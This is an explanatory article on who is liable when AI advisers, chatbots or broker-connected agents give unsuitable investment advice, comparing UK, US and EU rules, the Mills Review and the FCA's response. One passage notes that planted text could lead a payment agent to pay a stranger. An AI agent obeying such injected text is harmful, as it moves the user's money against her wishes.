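Suppose Ruth follows bad advice and puts 90% of her $40,000 in a stock fund, and stocks fall 40%. She has $25,600 left. A suitable portfolio would have left her $36,800, so the bad advice cost her $11,200. The remaining $3,200 of her loss is ordinary market risk, which no adviser insures against. Whether she can recover the $11,200 depends mainly on who ran the AI adviser and which country she lives in.

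### An authorised firm's assistant

If a British firm with permission to give advice ran the assistant, the firm owes Ruth the same duties as if an employee had advised her. The advice must be suitable, and the firm must comply with the Consumer Duty, which *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) summarises as a requirement to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Paypers reports that the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance even if a supplier built the system.

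Ruth would complain to the firm first. If its reply didn't satisfy her, she could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which costs her nothing and can order the firm to pay what suitable advice would have saved her. If the firm had gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme might pay instead, up to a limit.

In the United States, Ruth's rights depend on the type of firm. A registered investment adviser is a fiduciary. A broker has a narrower duty under Regulation Best Interest. This SEC rule, in force since 2020, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security. The broker generally has no duty to keep monitoring the investment afterwards, so it usually wouldn't have to notice if Ruth's plans changed a year later, though an adviser might.

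Recovering money is harder in the US than in the UK. The US has no free ombudsman that can order a firm to pay. Brokers' contracts usually require arbitration run by FINRA, and many advisers' contracts also require arbitration. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the federal law on investment advisers, so a claim against an adviser usually rests on state law or the contract. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces cash and securities that go missing when a broker fails, but it does not cover bad advice.

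### A general chatbot and the regulatory perimeter

British financial law regulates activities rather than types of company. A business needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, such as advising on investments, and does so "by way of business", which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. The same rule applies to a bank, a technology company or, in Mills's example, a dentist. The line between activities that need authorisation and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter. The FCA can recommend changes to it, but government and Parliament set it.

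A chatbot that tells Ruth to put $36,000 in a particular stock fund, after she describes her savings, seems to be making what the FCA calls a personal recommendation. The FCA nevertheless treats general-purpose chatbots as unregulated, though it says tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) explains that the usual tests fit badly because the developer didn't set out to give financial advice, the user hasn't engaged anyone, and it is unclear whether anything happens "by way of business".

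Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. His doubt is reasonable, because the case for an exemption weakens as products become more specialised. A chatbot with no account data answers questions on thousands of topics, including money, whereas a company that adds a finance dashboard, imports a user's investments and stores notes about her goals has clearly prepared for financial questions. If a court decided that such a service was giving regulated advice without authorisation, its operator could be committing a criminal offence.

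For now, a British client in Ruth's position could not take the chatbot's operator to the ombudsman or claim from the compensation scheme. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that only 40% of the 5,026 users of retail financial services surveyed in April correctly answered that there was no formal route for recourse over investment options suggested by a general-purpose AI tool. Mills notes that consumer protection law may help in some cases, but the client would have to pursue the company herself.

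US federal law defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It exempts publishers of genuine, impersonal financial commentary, such as newsletters. A chatbot with paying subscribers that discusses a user's own portfolio is hard to fit within that exemption, but no court seems to have decided the point.

Besides denying that ChatGPT is a fiduciary, OpenAI limited how much users could recover from it. As of 2025, its US terms of use capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that cap, about 2% of Ruth's $11,200. A court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the cap, but few people would risk the legal costs of challenging it.

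### An agent connected to a broker

Now suppose Ruth moved all $40,000 into an agentic account at Robinhood, and her agent bought the stock fund. At least two companies took part. An AI company supplied the model that chose the fund, and Robinhood executed the order.

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens following an agent's suggestion to following one from the internet or a friend. He adds that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

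The comparison works fairly well when a customer connects her own agent. Robinhood didn't choose the model, write its instructions or see the whole conversation. It still has a broker's ordinary duties, such as executing the order properly and keeping her assets safe, but it would be odd to hold it responsible for advice from another company's software.

The comparison with a friend works less well for Robinhood Agents, the version inside the app, because Robinhood selects the models, supplies market data, builds the trading tools and charges for use. US regulators decide based on the facts whether a broker has made a recommendation. Relevant facts include whether a message amounts to a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. An agent that reads the customer's portfolio and proposes a $36,000 purchase could meet both tests, and if regulators attributed the proposal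 to Robinhood, Regulation Best Interest would apply. If the customer only typed "buy $36,000 of this fund" and the agent carried out the order, Robinhood would have a much stronger case that it had made no recommendation.

Customers in both countries are generally entitled to a refund when a thief takes money from their account without authorisation. But Mills points out that payment rules assume a human approves each transaction. If planted text leads an agent to pay a stranger, a bank could argue that the customer must bear the loss because she authorised the agent and gave it access, even though she never wanted that payment. According to The Paypers, the FCA has asked British firms to consider whether they should accept payments from agents and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

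| Who advised or acted | Duty in the UK | Complaint and compensation in the UK | Duty in the US | Complaint and compensation in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised firm's assistant | The firm, with accountable senior managers | Ombudsman, and the compensation scheme if the firm has failed | The adviser as a fiduciary, or the broker when it makes a recommendation | Arbitration or court, with no scheme for bad advice |
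| A general chatbot | No financial adviser's duty, in the FCA's view | A claim under contract or consumer law | Unsettled, and OpenAI says it is not a fiduciary | Arbitration or court, with liability capped by the terms |
| The client's own agent, connected to a broker | The broker for handling the order, but probably nobody for choosing it | Ombudsman for the broker's own mistakes only | The same, and Robinhood denies giving advice | FINRA arbitration with the broker, and a capped claim against the AI company |

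### The Mills Review

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. It launched the work in January 2026 and published his findings on 6 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Mills drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the existing rules remain sound but come under strain as people hand more decisions to software.

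He describes five roles for the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. When AI is a consultant, it recommends and the human decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits. Ruth still decides for herself when she asks a chatbot where to put her money. She becomes an approver when her agent shows her each order, and an observer if she gives it a standing instruction to trade overnight.

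Mills judges that existing rules work well for the first three roles. In later roles, a firm may struggle to show that a customer understood thousands of small decisions, and the customer may lose money before she knows about it. Consent given once at the start may not be enough.

A general chatbot can influence a customer's decision without carrying out any regulated activity, which puts pressure on the regulatory perimeter at an earlier stage. Mills also found a competitive problem. Authorised firms told him that rules stop them from offering the personal help that unregulated chatbots can give without those restrictions. Customers may therefore get more personal help from companies that owe them fewer duties.

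Mills's first recommendation was to review how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, not to move the perimeter immediately. The review would finish within three to six months, and six months from publication is 6 January 2027. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

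He also suggested that the FCA seek new powers. One route is the designated activities regime, under which the Treasury can subject an activity to FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to be fully authorised. For chatbots, this could mean a duty to explain the lack of compensation or to test answers about pensions. Such a rule would be less demanding than a full suitability duty, so it might not help someone who had already lost money.

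### The FCA's response

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's reply on 19 October in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA is building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The FCA decided against the seventh, which was to create a public AI service to help people manage money, and will build on existing projects instead.

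Rusu said the aim on the perimeter was to "make the existing boundary clearer" rather than simply to expand the FCA's remit, as quoted in COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. She asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) infers that the FCA will not recommend extending the perimeter to general-purpose models, and notes that the FCA didn't say whether the disclaimers are voluntary. The FCA also set no deadline for them.

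Disclaimers would not create compensation, but they could correct the mistaken belief that it exists, and users who know they have no protection may check answers more carefully. Relying on disclaimers is also somewhat at odds with the FCA's guidance for authorised firms, under which a disclaimer rarely stops a personal recommendation from counting as one. With the same disclaimer, a bank would remain fully responsible, while a chatbot's operator would have no adviser's duty.

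The decision may not be permanent. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the perimeter for AI and advice may eventually have to shift, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. He wanted to use existing powers fully first. This matches the FCA's published approach of relying on existing frameworks rather than introducing extra regulations for AI.

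The FCA published 20 short case studies for authorised firms alongside the speech. They add no new requirements but give an ombudsman or a court a clearer idea of what a careful firm does. Good practice includes testing outcomes for different kinds of customer and securing a contractual right to be told about changes to a supplier's model. Mondaq adds that firms should not rely too heavily on human intervention to prevent bad outcomes. If people often have to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or its use.

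The FCA was firmer about agents a month later. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the regulator's expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The Paypers reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, and that the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. Activities that may need authorisation include advice, payment services, credit broking and financial promotions.

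Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on the same day, without some of its American features. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the British version cannot read bank balances or investments and does not give personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to connect it to UK banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. The regulatory perimeter therefore already affects what a large company is willing to offer, even without an enforcement case.

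### What American examiners will check

The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, published on 23 October 2026, use the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI to follow an executive order, but the legal standards are the same, according to the National Law Review. Examiners will check whether algorithms give advice that fits investors' profiles, whether firms describe their AI fairly and accurately, and whether firms' operations match what they told investors.

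If a registered adviser told Ruth that its AI considers her whole financial situation, but the AI's portfolios depended almost entirely on the word "aggressive", examiners could treat this as both a misleading statement and a breach of the duty of care. The misleading statement would be easier to prove, because examiners can compare a brochure with a system's behaviour without deciding how much a client with three years to go should hold in stocks.

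SEC examinations don't return money to clients directly. They can lead to enforcement, and the National Law Review warns firms that the documents they give examiners and their promises to fix faults may later serve as evidence in private lawsuits. But the SEC only examines firms that have registered with it or otherwise fall under its supervision, so it will not examine a general AI company that registers as neither an adviser nor a broker, even if many people ask the company's chatbot about their pensions.

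### European rules

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, said in May 2024 that investment firms using AI must still act in clients' best interests and give suitable advice, and that their management bodies remain responsible. ESMA also covered employees who consult a public chatbot without the firm's approval, so a firm still owes its duty to clients even if it never bought the tool.

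The EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not investment advice. An AI adviser that only recommends funds therefore avoids the Act's heaviest requirements, while a system that helps to decide whether a client gets a loan may not. Unless it is obvious, companies must also make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, but this disclosure does not tell a client whether the advice is suitable.

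New EU product liability rules will not let clients recover money lost through bad investment advice. The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly include software. They cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, such as files destroyed by faulty software, but exclude purely financial losses, such as those from a poorly chosen fund.

### Whether a duty needs a person behind it

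Andrew Lo, the MIT economist who co-wrote *One Size Fits None*, argues that a duty without personal consequences has "no teeth". A human adviser who betrays a client can lose his licence and reputation, and may go to prison for fraud. Instructing a model to "act as a fiduciary" may change its answers, but it faces none of these penalties if it fails.

One option is for the firm that deploys the model to owe the client the duty. Companies already answer for software, which cannot itself be punished. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

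The UK goes further by making named people responsible. Under its Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. Mondaq reports that managers must understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use, but need not be experts in how it works. No firm that responded to Mills wanted to change this system. The regime answers part of Lo's objection, because a manager's career depends on the model's behaviour.

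His objection is more convincing for faults that clients don't notice. Suppose a fault like Ruth's costs 10,000 clients $11,200 each, a total of $112 million, and only 5% of them notice and complain. Even if every complaint succeeds, the firm pays only $5.6 million. A firm that considered only that amount might decide against an expensive fix. An examiner who tests the model across many clients can find the fault without waiting for complaints, so a firm's duty has far more force when regulators run such tests.

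The threat of personal consequences has also had mixed results with human advisers. The licensed advisers in the Canadian portfolio study could lose their livelihoods for serious misconduct, yet their own habits explained more about clients' portfolios than the clients' circumstances did. Fear of punishment probably does more to prevent theft than to make advisers tailor their advice carefully.

The other reply is that strict duties may leave people with no advice at all. Mills reports that only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If better advice earned savers an extra 2 percentage points on that money, they would gain £6 billion a year. Hassans argues that extending financial regulation to every general-purpose model would be unworkable and would most likely result in models that refuse questions about money.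 The people who lost access would mostly be those who cannot afford an adviser.

Muse's limited British launch gives this argument some support. But Meta says it will seek any licences it needs, so a strict rule may delay a service rather than prevent it. And free advice has value only if it is good enough. mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools* quotes Sophie Legrand-Green, a consumer policy specialist, who warns that people may act on unsuitable recommendations with no clear accountability or redress. She also thinks free tools could undermine the regulated services that offer protection.

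Hassans suggests an approach between these extremes, such as granting permission for a narrow set of products or customers and widening it as evidence grows. An AI adviser might start with emergency savings and expensive debt, where the right answer is often clear and a mistake rarely costs $11,200. It could move on to pensions once its operator had shown that the advice changed when the facts did. Clients seem better served by a limited service with full compensation rights than by an unlimited one with a disclaimer.

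### Who else pays the adviser

A client who pays nothing for automated advice has reason to ask how the service's operator earns money. Mills lists subscription tiers, referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing as business models that could develop outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapt. In each of the last three, a third party may pay to influence what the client sees.

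OpenAI's plan to let users apply for recommended credit cards inside ChatGPT could create a conflict of interest. Suppose card A pays the operator $150 for each approved customer and card B pays nothing, but B would cost the client $80 less a year. A fiduciary would have to remove or disclose this conflict. The operator of a chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter has no such duty, although general consumer law still prohibits it from misleading the client. In the UK, an operator that arranged the application could well be credit broking, which needs authorisation.

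Advertising is a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, for US users on the Free and Go plans, and said that advertisers would not influence answers. Those plans gained access to the finance feature in October. Even if the answers stay independent, a fund company's advertisement beside a question about retirement reaches someone about to make a decision, who may not distinguish the advertisement from the answer.

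Brokers' incentives raise a different concern, because many brokers earn more when customers trade more. Robinhood doesn't charge commission on stock trades, but receives payments from the trading firms it sends customers' orders to. A broker that earned 10 cents per order would make $5.20 a year from a customer who placed one order a week, and $260 from an agent that placed 50 a week, whether or not the agent's trades made money. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told Roberts's magazine that the company wants to be the best place in the world for "active traders". This doesn't prove that Robinhood's agents encourage trading, but an examiner could check by giving the same client's details to agents with different operators and counting the orders they propose.

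In 2020 Robinhood paid $65 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled customers about these payments and failed to get them the best prices. The SEC calculated that worse prices had cost customers $34.1 million, even after subtracting the commissions they saved. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. The UK and the EU ban such payments for ordinary clients' orders, so this conflict of interest arises mainly in the US.

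Disclosure is the usual American remedy for conflicts of interest, but it may not work well with a persuasive model. In the fund-fee experiment, people who knew about the bank's bonus followed its chatbot just as readily as people who didn't. In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts arising from predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Its 2027 priorities include economic conflicts such as fee rebates and how advisers manage clients' cash.

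### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court seems to have held the operator of a language-model adviser liable for unsuitable advice. The closest American cases concern what firms said about automated services.

In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Because the charges concerned the firms' claims about AI, the SEC did not need to decide whether any client's portfolio was suitable.

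In a larger case, Charles Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had not told clients of its robo-adviser how it set the share of their portfolios held in cash. The SEC found that Schwab's analysis showed the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions, while Schwab's bank earned money by lending the cash out. Schwab did not admit or deny the findings. The conflict of interest lay in a fixed allocation, which investigators could examine and trace to a business decision. This would be harder to do with a preference that a language model had picked up in training.

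Even if many clients had good claims, few cases would be visible, because clients often don't notice bad advice and arbitration with an AI company may leave no public record. According to Legal 500, the FCA intends to require firms to report significant AI failures and near misses as major incidents. This could reveal problems at authorised firms before clients notice them, but it would not cover a general chatbot outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter.
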